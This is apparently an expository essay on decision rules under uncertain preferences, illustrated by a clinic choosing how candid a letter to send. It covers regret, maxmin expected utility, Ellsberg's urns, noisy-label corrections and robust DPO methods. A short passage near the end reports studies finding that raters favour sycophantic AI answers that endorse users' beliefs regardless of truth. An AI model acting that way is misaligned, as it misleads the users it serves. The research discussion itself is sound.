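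| Letter | Shortfall at w = 0.5 | Shortfall at w = 0.9 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tactful | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gentle | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Under minimax regret, the clinic sends the blunt letter, which has the smallest maximum regret unless the range extends below 0.3. Under maximin, it would send the tactful letter, because maximin doesn't count the three points that patients would lose at the top of the range.

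Regret also solves the problem of the missing zero. Adding the same amount to the scores of all three letters at a given $w$ leaves every shortfall unchanged, even if that amount varies with $w$. This is a serious advantage when scores are inferred from comparisons, and maximin, conditional value at risk and the entropic rule all lack it. The unit still matters, because if one candidate reward function uses larger numbers than the others, its shortfalls will dominate.

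The drawback is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the clinic could also hold group meetings, which would score 10 if patients were evenly divided and lose 2.5 points for each additional 10 percentage points of patients who want candour. At $w = 0.5$ the blunt letter now falls short by 5 and the tactful letter by 4, while at $w = 0.9$ the meetings fall short by 9. Adding this option makes the clinic switch from the blunt letter to the tactful one, even though it does not hold the meetings. Defenders can reply that a shortfall is meaningful only relative to what was possible, but the clinic then has to be careful about which options it lists. Regret can also be used to choose which question to ask next.

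### Several priors instead of one

All the rules that start from a posterior assume that the clinic can name one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg where this is hard. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability explains this, because indifference between the colours in urn B implies a probability of one half for each, which would make the two urns equally attractive.

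Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have too little information about urn B to form one prior. They consider a set $C$ of priors instead and value each option by its lowest expected utility:

$$V(a) = \min_{P \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_P[u(a)]$$

If the set runs from 40 to 60 per cent black, a $100 bet on either colour in urn B is worth $40 to someone who values money in proportion to its amount, while the same bet on urn A is worth $50.

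The theory weakens a standard axiom, independence, under which a person who prefers one option to another must keep that preference when both are mixed in the same way with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. Betting half the stake on black and half on red in urn B pays $50 for certain, so the mixture is better than either bet alone. They therefore require independence only for mixtures with a sure thing, and add that mixing two equally good options never makes a person worse off. A person satisfies these assumptions, along with others such as consistent ranking, exactly when she acts as if she were maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of priors.

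With *maxmin expected utility*, the clinic can use probabilities for the noise and a set of priors for the bias. Suppose some staff think the labels contain no shared bias, and others think they overstate the demand for candour by 12 points. The posterior means are then 0.69 and 0.57, which give the blunt letter expected scores of 6.9 and 5.7. The lower score is below 6, so the clinic sends the tactful letter. The rule becomes expected value if the set contains only one prior, and maximin if it contains every distribution over the neighbourhood.

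The lowest expected score ignores how many of the staff believe in the bias, or how firmly. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) keep that information in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. They assign weights $\mu_k$ to the different priors, pass each expected utility through a curved function φ, and average:

$$V(a) = \sum_k \mu_k\, \varphi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_k[u(a)]\bigr)$$

If φ is a straight line, the smooth rule is the same as expected value, averaged over all the uncertainty. If $\varphi(x) = -e^{-x/\beta}$, it ranks options as the entropic rule would if applied to the expected scores under each prior. When the staff give the two views even odds, the blunt letter averages 6.3, so expected value selects it. The smooth rule switches to the tactful letter when β is below about 0.5. If the staff thought the 12-point bias very unlikely, the smooth rule would mostly discount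 it, while maxmin expected utility would still choose the tactful letter.

Many of these rules share one form. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) cites a theorem that anyone who dislikes unknown odds and satisfies some standard axioms acts as if an adversary chose the probabilities, subject to a penalty for each choice. Under expected value, the penalty is infinite for every distribution except one. Under maxmin expected utility, it is zero for distributions in the set and infinite for the rest. Under the entropic rule, it is proportional to KL divergence. Minimax regret doesn't fit this form, because the value it gives an option depends on which other options are available.

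### Sets of distributions over utility functions

Preference robust optimisation, which takes the worst case over all utility functions that fit a person's answers, struggles when the answers conflict. In *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) treat the utility function as random. They consider a set of probability distributions over utility functions and choose the option with the best result under the worst distribution. A contradictory answer then counts as another draw from the distribution, so it doesn't have to fit with the rest.

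Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a survey of 100 imaginary customers who compare three cars. Sixty-five per cent prefer the Camry to the Fusion, 73 per cent prefer the Fusion to the Malibu, and 53 per cent prefer the Camry to the Malibu. Majority votes rank the cars Camry, Fusion, Malibu, but only 38 per cent of the customers hold that ranking. A method that admits only utility functions with the majority's ranking therefore excludes most of the people it is meant to represent. Hu and colleagues instead allow any distribution of rankings that reproduces the three percentages. Under those distributions, the share of customers who like the Camry best can be anywhere from 38 to 53 per cent, and the Fusion's share anywhere from 20 to 35. A company that wants to please as many customers as possible in the worst case would build something like the Camry.

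Hu and colleagues say their method is less conservative than taking the worst utility function. This is true only if the data rule out the distribution that puts all its weight on that function. Otherwise, the two methods give the same answer.

The clinic's neighbourhood already has this form. Each patient has one of two utility functions, and $w$ measures how common each one is. If the clinic instead judged each letter by its worst utility function, it would consider only the patients who like that letter least. The blunt and gentle letters would both score 0, and the clinic would send the tactful letter even if 99 per cent of patients wanted candour.

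### What Ellsberg's choices show

Ellsberg's best-known example uses one urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The last column gives the lowest expected payoff over every possible mix of red and yellow.

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
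| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. In both cases they choose the bet with known odds, as maxmin expected utility predicts. But their choices violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, that a result two options share should not affect the choice between them. Bets 3 and 4 are the same as bets 1 and 2, except that both pay 10 instead of 0 if the ball is yellow, so anyone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should also prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

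Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the many experiments that Ellsberg's urns inspired. Defenders of worst-case rules think it makes sense for people in these experiments to avoid odds they know little about. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as a mistake. They argue that in ordinary life, whoever offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, as a used-car dealer does. People learn to distrust such offers and carry the habit into laboratories, where nobody can tamper with the urn. They cite an experiment by Halevy (2007), in which 96 per cent of the subjects who correctly combined the known probabilities of two-stage lotteries were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of the other subjects avoided it.

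This is good evidence that the two tendencies go together, but it doesn't prove that avoiding unknown odds is an error. Some people may simply dislike risks that resolve in stages. The explanation based on opponents could also justify caution when options come from a search for the highest estimated reward. Such a search tends to pick overrated answers, much as a dealer tends to offer cars that buyers overvalue. A correct posterior would already discount those answers, but a developer who doubts the posterior has a reason for caution that Ellsberg's subjects lacked.

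The stronger argument for worst-case rules rests on a lack of data, not on how people behave in laboratories. The clinic can justify a distribution for the noise by counting labels, but it has no comparable data for the bias. It chose the bias's mean of zero and standard deviation of 10 points for convenience. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys models for beliefs that a single prior cannot express.

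*Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates what the evidence supports from what a decision-maker has to add. It calls an option objectively rational if it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across those priors is at least as high as the alternative's. With posterior means of 0.69 and 0.57, neither the blunt letter nor the tactful one is objectively rational for the clinic. The clinic still has to choose, and one way is to compare the letters' worst cases. If the means had been 0.69 and 0.63, both criteria would have favoured the blunt letter.

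### Plans that change after new information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main objection concerns decisions made in stages. Suppose someone plans to follow bet 4, collecting 10 if the ball is yellow and otherwise betting on red. She then learns that the ball is not yellow. Across the priors in her set, the chance of black now ranges from one third to 1, and the chance of red from 0 to two thirds. At worst, a bet on black is worth 3.33 and a bet on red is worth 0, so she bets on black. She has then effectively taken bet 3, which she had ranked below bet 4.

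If she does not foresee the switch, she can lose money for certain. She might pay a small fee for the chance to follow bet 4 when she could have had bet 3 for free. After switching, she has the payoffs of bet 3 minus the fee, which is worse than taking bet 3 for free, whatever colour comes up.

If she does foresee the switch, she would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow, because she can then keep to her plan. She might even pay to avoid the information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this absurd, especially in a theory designed for people who lack information.

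She could also stick to her plan through willpower, but then her choice depends on money she has already spent. Suppose she can pay a fee in advance to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. At a fee of 3, she pays it and plans to bet on red. At a fee of 4, she declines and plans to bet on black. When she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the two cases differ only in the 3 she has paid in the first, yet she bets on different colours.

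To repair the theory, Hanany and Klibanoff discard whichever priors would cause a change of plan. In this example, those are the priors that give red a probability below one sixth. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a person's beliefs about the urn shouldn't depend on what she planned to do. Epstein and Schneider instead restrict the theory to sets of priors that cannot cause reversals. For this piece of information, the set would have to include a prior that gives black a probability of one ninth, although everyone knows that a third of the balls are black.

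Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but disputes the conclusion. He argues that a theory can't at once allow every attitude to ambiguity, make each choice depend only on what can still happen, and guarantee that people keep to their plans. He gives up the last and assumes that people foresee their changes of mind. In his account, the person who refuses information still values it, but she values commitment more. If she could bind herself to the plan, she would have no reason to avoid learning the colour. He agrees that failing to foresee the switch is irrational.

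Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate the appeal to commitment. In their view, a smoker who throws away her cigarettes is protecting herself against a craving she cannot argue away, but a person constructs her own model of uncertainty and can revise it when it leads her to refuse evidence. Siniscalchi answers that she may reflect on her preferences and still endorse them, in which case a critic who finds them embarrassing is expressing his own preference.

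How much the objection matters to the clinic depends on whether it will revisit the decision. If it picks a letter once and never surveys again, it will have no later chance to depart from its plan. If it intends to collect more labels, as AI developers usually do, it has to decide how to update its set of priors. An organisation can commit to a plan more easily than a person can, for instance by writing down in advance which results would make it change the letter. It would then have no reason to refuse free data, but it might later be following a plan that its current evidence no longer supports.

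The objection applies to some rules more than others. When the entropic rule uses a single posterior and judges final results, it is a form of expected utility and so satisfies the sure-thing principle. Anyone who follows it will keep to her plans and never pay to avoid information. Conditional value at risk can lead someone to reverse a plan, because the worst tenth of the posterior may contain different cases after new evidence arrives. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly leave minimax regret out of their critique.

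### Where the set ends

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also complain that worst-case models replace a subjective prior with a subjective set of priors, which gives the modeller more freedom to obtain any result. In the clinic's case, a small change to the limit of the set can change the decision. If the staff allow for a bias of up to 8 points, the blunt letter's lowest expected score is 6.1 and they send it. If they extend the limit to 10 points, its lowest expected score is 5.9 and they send the tactful letter. If the clinic used expected value instead, giving a small probability to biases between 8 and 10 points would hardly change its estimate.

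The axioms don't determine where the clinic should stop. Nehring (2016) argues that a theorem of this kind gives a compact description of behaviour, and that formal inference from behaviour alone can't establish anything about the beliefs behind it. So even if Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms are correct, they show only that a cautious person acts as if she had some set of priors, not which set the evidence about a particular group of raters supports.

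The smooth and entropic rules avoid the sharp cutoff, but they need a value for β, which is no easier to justify. Expected value needs a full distribution for the bias, which the clinic also had to make up. With maxmin expected utility, the clinic can at least reduce its doubts to whether its labels could plausibly overstate the demand for candour by more than 9 points. An expected-value maximiser would also want to know how probable that is. If the clinic has evidence about that probability, maxmin expected utility does not use it.

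## Noisy labels

The case for using probabilities is strongest for independent errors, because repeated questions and label counts give the clinic evidence about them. The clinic has no such evidence about shared bias.

### Correcting for random flips

If each patient gives the opposite of her real answer with probability ε, whichever answer that is, the expected share of labels for candour is $p = w + \varepsilon(1-2w)$, as before. Solving for $w$ gives the correction:

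$$w = \frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

An observed share of 70 per cent implies a true share of 75 per cent if patients make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent if they make mistakes 20 per cent of the time.

The correction always moves the share away from one half. The clinic's 70 per cent is already above its threshold of 60, so correcting for symmetric flips at any rate below one half would not change its choice of letter. But flips could hide a good reason to send the blunt letter. If 65 per cent of patients want candour and 20 per cent of labels are flipped, only 59 per cent of labels will favour candour. A clinic that ignores the flips will usually send the tactful letter, and more labels will make it more confident in that choice.

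All this assumes that slips are equally common in both directions. If patients who want the news broken softly choose candour by mistake 25 per cent of the time, and patients who want candour never slip, an observed 70 per cent for candour means a true 60 per cent. Two answers per patient are too few to estimate both slip rates along with $w$, but three are enough in principle if the slips are independent and patients give their real answer more often than not.

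Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ also multiplies the standard error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With 100 labels, the standard error grows from 4.6 points to 5.7 at a slip rate of 10 per cent and to 7.6 at 20 per cent. To regain the lost precision, the clinic needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or 1.6 times as many at 10 per cent, 2.8 at 20 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent.

Without slips, the 95 per cent range around an estimate of 70 per cent becomes narrower than the break-even radius at about 81 labels. (The earlier figure of 84 came from rounding 1.96 standard errors up to 2.) The table shows how slips raise the number of labels needed when the true share is 70 per cent and the clinic knows the slip rate.

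| Slip rate (%) | Expected share of labels for candour (%) | Share at which the letter should change (%) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 | 81 |
| 10 | 66 | 58 | 135 |
| 20 | 62 | 56 | 251 |
| 30 | 58 | 54 | 585 |
| 40 | 54 | 52 | 2,386 |

These figures assume that the sample comes out exactly as expected, but by chance it will fall short about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of clearing the threshold, the clinic needs roughly twice as many labels, or about 165 if nobody makes labelling mistakes.

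A clinic that maximises expected value can build the flips into its model of the labels. With 28 of 40 labels for candour, a uniform prior and a slip rate of 10 per cent, doing so raises the posterior mean from 0.69 to 0.74. The standard deviation also rises, from 0.07 to 0.09, but the chance that the tactful letter is better still falls from about 11 per cent to about 7. A clinic that follows maximin and responds to noisy answers by enlarging the radius plans for a lower share than it observed, although the slips had already made the observed share too low.

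### The two rules with 40 labels

Now suppose that nobody slips, so the only error is chance variation in who was asked. With 40 labels and a uniform prior, a clinic that maximises expected value sends the blunt letter if at least 25 labels favour candour. If it applies maximin to a 95 per cent range, it needs at least 30. The binomial distribution gives the average number of points each rule loses compared with always sending the better letter:

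| True share (%) | Loss under expected value | Loss under maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | Under 0.01 |
| 55 | 0.11 | Under 0.01 |
| 65 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 70 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

Maximin scores about a tenth of a point higher than expected value when the tactful letter is better, and up to seven tenths lower when the blunt one is. A clinic that cares only about avoiding low scores might still prefer maximin, since at a true share of 50 per cent patients give an average of 6.00 under maximin and 5.92 under expected value. But that gain is small compared with the possible loss. With 400 labels and a true share of 70 per cent, the clinic sends the blunt letter at least about 99 per cent of the time under either rule, so the choice between them hardly matters.

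Sampling noise does more harm when many options compete and some have few labels. Suppose one AI answer has won 4 of its 5 comparisons and another has won 300 of 400. A developer who goes by the raw win rate picks the first, at 80 per cent against 75. With a uniform prior, the posterior means are 71 and 75 per cent, so maximising expected value means choosing the second. Maximin also selects the second, because the bottom of the 95 per cent range is about 45 per cent for the first answer and 71 for the second. Both rules avoid choosing the first answer on the strength of a few lucky comparisons.

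*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents a worst-case version of DPO for this situation. The method subtracts a penalty from each option's estimated reward, with larger penalties for options that raters have seldom compared. In a simulated grid world with very uneven numbers of comparisons, it achieved an average return of 0.609, against 0.570 for ordinary DPO, and broke the safety constraints 73 per cent less often. A related adjustment to a small language model left its accuracy at 58 per cent, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Ordinary DPO doesn't adjust its estimate for uncertainty, so the grid-world result favours caution over as-if optimisation. It doesn't show that maximin does better than using a posterior, and the experiment tested the effect of having few comparisons for some options, rather than flipped labels.

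### When one wrong answer excludes the truth

Preference robust optimisation treats each answer as a hard constraint on the set of values a person might hold, so one mistake can exclude her true values, and no later answer can restore them. Someone who errs independently on 10 per cent of questions has only a 35 per cent chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly. Chen and Liu point out that most work on such sets assumes that people answer consistently.

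Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, repair the method by counting mistakes. A person chooses among options such as houses to rent, and her utility is a weighted average of criteria such as rent, location and number of bedrooms. The computer draws several thousand lists of weights at random and counts how many of her answers would be mistakes if each list were her true weights. It keeps every list with at most $k$ more mistakes than the best-fitting one, where $k$ is 2 in most of the experiments. It keeps asking questions until the same option is best under every remaining list.

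The method works because wrong lists accumulate mistakes faster than the true one. When a wrong list and the true list disagree on a question, a correct answer from the person adds a mistake to the wrong list, and a slip adds one to the true list. After $K$ such questions, the wrong list has on average $K(1-2\varepsilon)$ more mistakes than the true one, with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{K\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$. With a slip rate of 10 per cent and ten questions, the average gap is 8 and the standard deviation 1.9, so the wrong list has about a 1 per cent chance of staying within two mistakes of the true one. The true list drops out only if slips outnumber correct answers by at least three on the questions that separate it from some rival.

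Escamocher and colleagues compared this approach with a Bayesian method and with minimax regret under hard constraints. Simulated people chose among 1,000 options with three to six criteria and gave wrong answers to 10 per cent of the questions. Accuracy is the share of 100 trials in which the method recommended the option that was actually best.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average number of questions | Seconds per question |
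|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, hard constraints | 28–60 | 5–17 | 3.4–4.1 |
| Bayesian | 97–100 | 12–36 | 2.6–5.5 |
| Within two mistakes, quick choice of question | 97–100 | 11–36 | 0.04 |
| Within two mistakes, question that splits the set evenly | 99–100 | 12–28 | 0.3–4.8 |

Hard constraints gave quick answers that were often wrong. With three criteria, the method asked 4.6 questions on average. A person has about a 62 per cent chance of answering that many correctly, which is close to the method's accuracy of 60 per cent. With six criteria, it asked 16.7 questions and its accuracy fell to 28 per cent. The other methods were about equally accurate, with a difference of three trials in 100 that could easily be chance. The main advantage of counting mistakes was speed. With six criteria, the version that splits the set evenly also needed fewer questions than the Bayesian method, 28 against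 36.

The experiment tests how to build the set of remaining lists, so it doesn't show that regret is a worse rule than expected value. Once all the lists in the set favour the same option, anyone who accepts the set will choose that option, whether by expected value, maximin or minimax regret. The experiment also favours methods that assume a constant slip rate, because the simulated people, unlike real raters, slipped equally often on easy and hard questions.

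The number $k$ acts as a radius, and someone has to choose it. In a further test with four criteria and 10,000 lists, Escamocher and colleagues kept $k$ at 2 and varied the slip rate. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent up to a slip rate of 15 per cent, then fell to 94 per cent at a slip rate of 20 per cent and 88 per cent at 25 per cent. They expect that a larger $k$ would restore accuracy but require more questions.

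Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) had already allowed for inconsistent answers in *Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion*. Their integer program has a yes-or-no variable for each answer, which lets the computer treat that answer as reversed, and it caps the number of reversals. This approach is difficult because there are many possible combinations of wrong answers, with 190 ways for 2 of 20 answers to be wrong and 91,390 ways for 4 of 40. Each combination can leave a separate region of possible values, so Escamocher and colleagues work with a random sample of weights instead of describing the whole set.

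Chen and Liu drop the set and estimate the utility function and the typical size of the response error together, choosing the pair that makes the recorded answers most probable. The function must still meet conditions, such as that it represent a preference for more money over less and an aversion to risk. A surprising answer makes some functions less probable but excludes none. The method returns a single best estimate, so an investor who maximises expected utility with it is again using as-if optimisation. Chen and Liu do prove bounds on how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth.

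### Corrections for AI training

Developers can apply the flip correction to the training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) did this for DPO in *Provably Robust DPO*. If ℓ is the loss for the recorded label and ℓ′ the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Let $T$ be the loss for the true label and $F$ the loss for the false one. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is true, and the numerator of the corrected loss is $(1-\varepsilon)T - \varepsilon F$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is false, and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)F - \varepsilon T$. The terms in $F$ cancel in the average, leaving $(1-2\varepsilon)T$. Dividing by the denominator, $1-2\varepsilon$, gives $T$, so the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on clean labels.

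An older and simpler remedy, conservative DPO, instead uses $(1-\varepsilon)\ell + \varepsilon\ell'$. It differs from the corrected loss only in a sign and a divisor, but it pushes the model in the opposite direction. If 70 per cent of labels favour an answer, ordinary DPO learns a score gap of 0.85. At ε = 0.1, the corrected loss raises the gap to 1.10 and the conservative loss lowers it to 0.66. The corrected loss recovers the true gap when the assumed flip rate is right. But when all the labels for a pair agree, as they must if there is only one, the corrected loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so something else has to stop the model from becoming ever more confident.

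The correction also needs one known flip rate for all labels. Later in 2024, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, dropped that requirement. They give each comparison $i$ its own error term $\delta_i$, so that the probability of its label is $\sigma(\text{gap} + \delta_i)$, and they charge a penalty of λ per unit of $\delta_i$ so that most of the terms stay at zero. For a given reward model, the best error term is

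$$\delta_i = \max\Bigl\{\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{\lambda} - 1\Bigr) - \text{gap},\; 0\Bigr\}$$

Under ordinary training, a label's influence on the model grows as the model gives that label a lower probability, up to a limit of 1. The error term lowers that limit to λ. With λ at 0.1, a badly mistaken label has no more influence than any other label whose preferred option scores less than 2.2 above the alternative.

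Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward estimate improves as fast as it would with clean data if there are no more wrong labels than scores to be learned. If a fixed 10 per cent of labels are wrong, the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset and the theorem's bound on the error stops shrinking.

They tested the method on three simulated robots, with labels from a program that made different kinds of mistake. One version erred mostly on close comparisons, another gave too much weight to the most recent movements, and a third reversed the clearest comparisons. The method had a higher average return than ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain came on a hopping robot with many errors on close comparisons, where the return rose from 36 to 65 per cent of what training on the true reward achieves. Many of the other differences were smaller than the variation between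 runs. When the program reversed the largest number of clear comparisons, neither method exceeded 26 per cent of the return from training on the true reward.

### How much noise ordinary training tolerates

Symmetric flips shrink the majority of labels favouring one of two options, but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies how such flips affect DPO and two similar methods, measuring how often a trained model picks the option that clean labels would favour.

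Im and Li's theorem concerns data that form two clusters inside the language model, with opposite preferences in each. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the error rate stays close to zero until the flip rate is just below one half, and this threshold moves closer to one half as the number of labels grows. If the clusters are loose, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the same factor as in the clinic's calculation. Im and Li then trained language models with 0 to 50 per cent of labels flipped. Accuracy began to fall at a higher flip rate on a topic where the two clusters were far apart than on one where they were closer.

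These results are more reassuring about the order in which a model ranks two answers than about the size of the gap between them. The clinic's decision depends on that size, because the clinic changes its letters at 60 per cent and not at 50. Im and Li also cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular public dataset, are wrong. At a flip rate of 25 per cent, a developer needs about four times as many labels for the same precision.

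*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies the next stage, in which the developer searches for answers with a high estimated reward. A large reward model stood in for people and labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then picked the answer that a small model scored highest out of $N$, and used the large model to measure its true reward. As $N$ grows, the true reward typically rises and then levels off or falls, because the search starts to pick answers that the small model overrates.

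The highest achievable true reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels. Drawing the labels from the Bradley–Terry model changed 33.6 per cent of them, but the same formula still fitted well, though slightly less closely, so extra labels helped despite the noise. Returns diminish quickly with or without noise, since going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

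Their theory also offers a way to limit the damage without optimising for the worst case, which is to keep the trained system's KL divergence from its starting point below about the logarithm of the number of labels. Ten times as many labels would then justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. Aouad and colleagues found the best stopping points by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do, so the practical value of this advice is still unproven.

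### DPO-PRO with flipped labels

Kim and colleagues tested whether guarding against the worst case improves on ordinary training when labels are noisy. They compared DPO-PRO, which lets an adversary change only the preference probabilities, with ordinary DPO and with Dr. DPO, an earlier method that lets the adversary reweight the whole dataset. A reward model supplied the true preference probability $q^*$ for each pair of AI answers. They added noise by replacing $q^*$ with $(1-\alpha)q^* + \alpha(1-q^*)$, the average result of flipping a share $\alpha$ of the labels. None of the methods was given $\alpha$.

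The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each trained model's answer beat the dataset's preferred answer, as judged by the reward model and then by a separate AI judge.

| Method | Reward model, no flips | 30% flips | 60% flips | AI judge, no flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
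| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level when the reward model is the judge. But in their figures for 30 per cent noise, Dr. DPO comes first, ordinary DPO second and every version of DPO-PRO below them. The order is the same with the AI judge and by average reward. Some of the gaps are under one percentage point and the paper gives no error bars, so the safest reading is that DPO-PRO showed no advantage at 30 per cent.

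The flip correction suggests why. Suppose people really prefer an answer 90 per cent of the time. With 30 per cent flips, the training data show 66 per cent. Someone who knew the flip rate would correct this back to 90, but DPO-PRO at a radius of 0.1 lowers the 66 to 51 per cent and so learns almost nothing from the pair. The flips make the data understate people's preference, but the adversary adjusts as if the data overstated it.

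At 60 per cent flips, all three versions of DPO-PRO beat both rivals on every measure. But the answer that people prefer 90 per cent of the time then has only 42 per cent support in the data, so ordinary DPO learns to avoid it. DPO-PRO at a radius of 0.1 allows for support as high as 58 per cent. Because that range includes 50 per cent, it learns no preference, which is better than learning the wrong one. DPO-PRO may therefore do better because it learns less from the labels. Independent mistakes are also unlikely to flip this many labels, because people who are trying to answer honestly rarely choose the option they like less more than half the time. A misunderstanding shared by most raters could flip them, but a developer who discovered it could reverse the labels.

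The effects were larger in the public-health task, where a language model writes rules for allocating health workers' calls. The researchers tested only one radius, 0.1, and used an AI model to judge the outcomes.

| Method | Win rate, no flips (%) | Win rate, 30% flips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DPO-PRO | 35.3 | 63.9 |

DPO-PRO did worst on clean labels and best on noisy ones. This is the strongest result for a worst-case method under moderate noise. However, it is puzzling that both robust methods did much better after the researchers corrupted their training data, DPO-PRO by almost 29 points, because flipped labels contain less information about what the judge prefers. The noise may have reduced overfitting, or results may vary widely between training runs. Repeated runs would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports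 only one figure for each setting.

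## Biased raters and raters who hold different values

A bias that raters share can push the clinic's estimate in either direction. Asking the same people again can reveal random slips, but not a shared bias. Raters may also disagree because they want different things. In that case nobody has made a mistake, and the clinic has to decide how much weight to give each patient's wishes.

### Biases that researchers have measured

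People tend to think well of an assistant that agrees with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports user studies in which people held discussions with an AI system in one of four styles, from objective to strongly sycophantic. A sycophantic system endorses what its user believes, whether or not it is true. Participants gave the objective style a mean rating of 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic style 4.47. But people may reasonably value respect in an assistant, so the gap isn't necessarily an error. Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied preference labels and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

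Raters also choose long answers more often than short ones. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) analysed 30,847 judgements by 227 people from MultiPref, a public dataset of preferences between AI answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters chose the longer one about 73 per cent of the time (log-odds of 0.99). They chose answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain ones about as often. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a smaller length bias in people's choices, describing it as consistent but modest.

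The 73 per cent figure counts every win by a longer answer, but longer answers sometimes contain more of what the reader needs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of individual traits. They used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait, which was length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. On average, having more of the trait correlated slightly negatively with winning (−0.12), and people chose the flattering version about half the time. Part of the apparent preference for long answers may therefore be a preference for what they usually contain.

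The measurements of how confident tone affects ratings come from AI judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive, which shifted the judges' outcome probabilities by about 0.04 to 0.11 under the baseline procedure. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), AI models scored hedged interview answers 2.610 on average and confident ones 3.276. These results matter to developers who use AI judges in place of people, but they don't show how the clinic's patients respond to a confident letter.

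Removing the effect of a trait can also remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work on two corrections for length. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

### A bias with a known direction

Suppose the clinic's staff believe that people who answer surveys like candour at least as much as other patients do, and are confident that this bias inflates the result by no more than 15 percentage points. If 70 per cent of a very large sample choose candour, the true share is then between 55 and 70 per cent.

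More labels never narrow that range, because a true share of 55 per cent with a bias of 15 points produces the same labels as a true share of 70 per cent with no bias. If the prior for the true share is flat, its posterior is the distribution of 70 per cent minus the bias, where the bias follows its prior.

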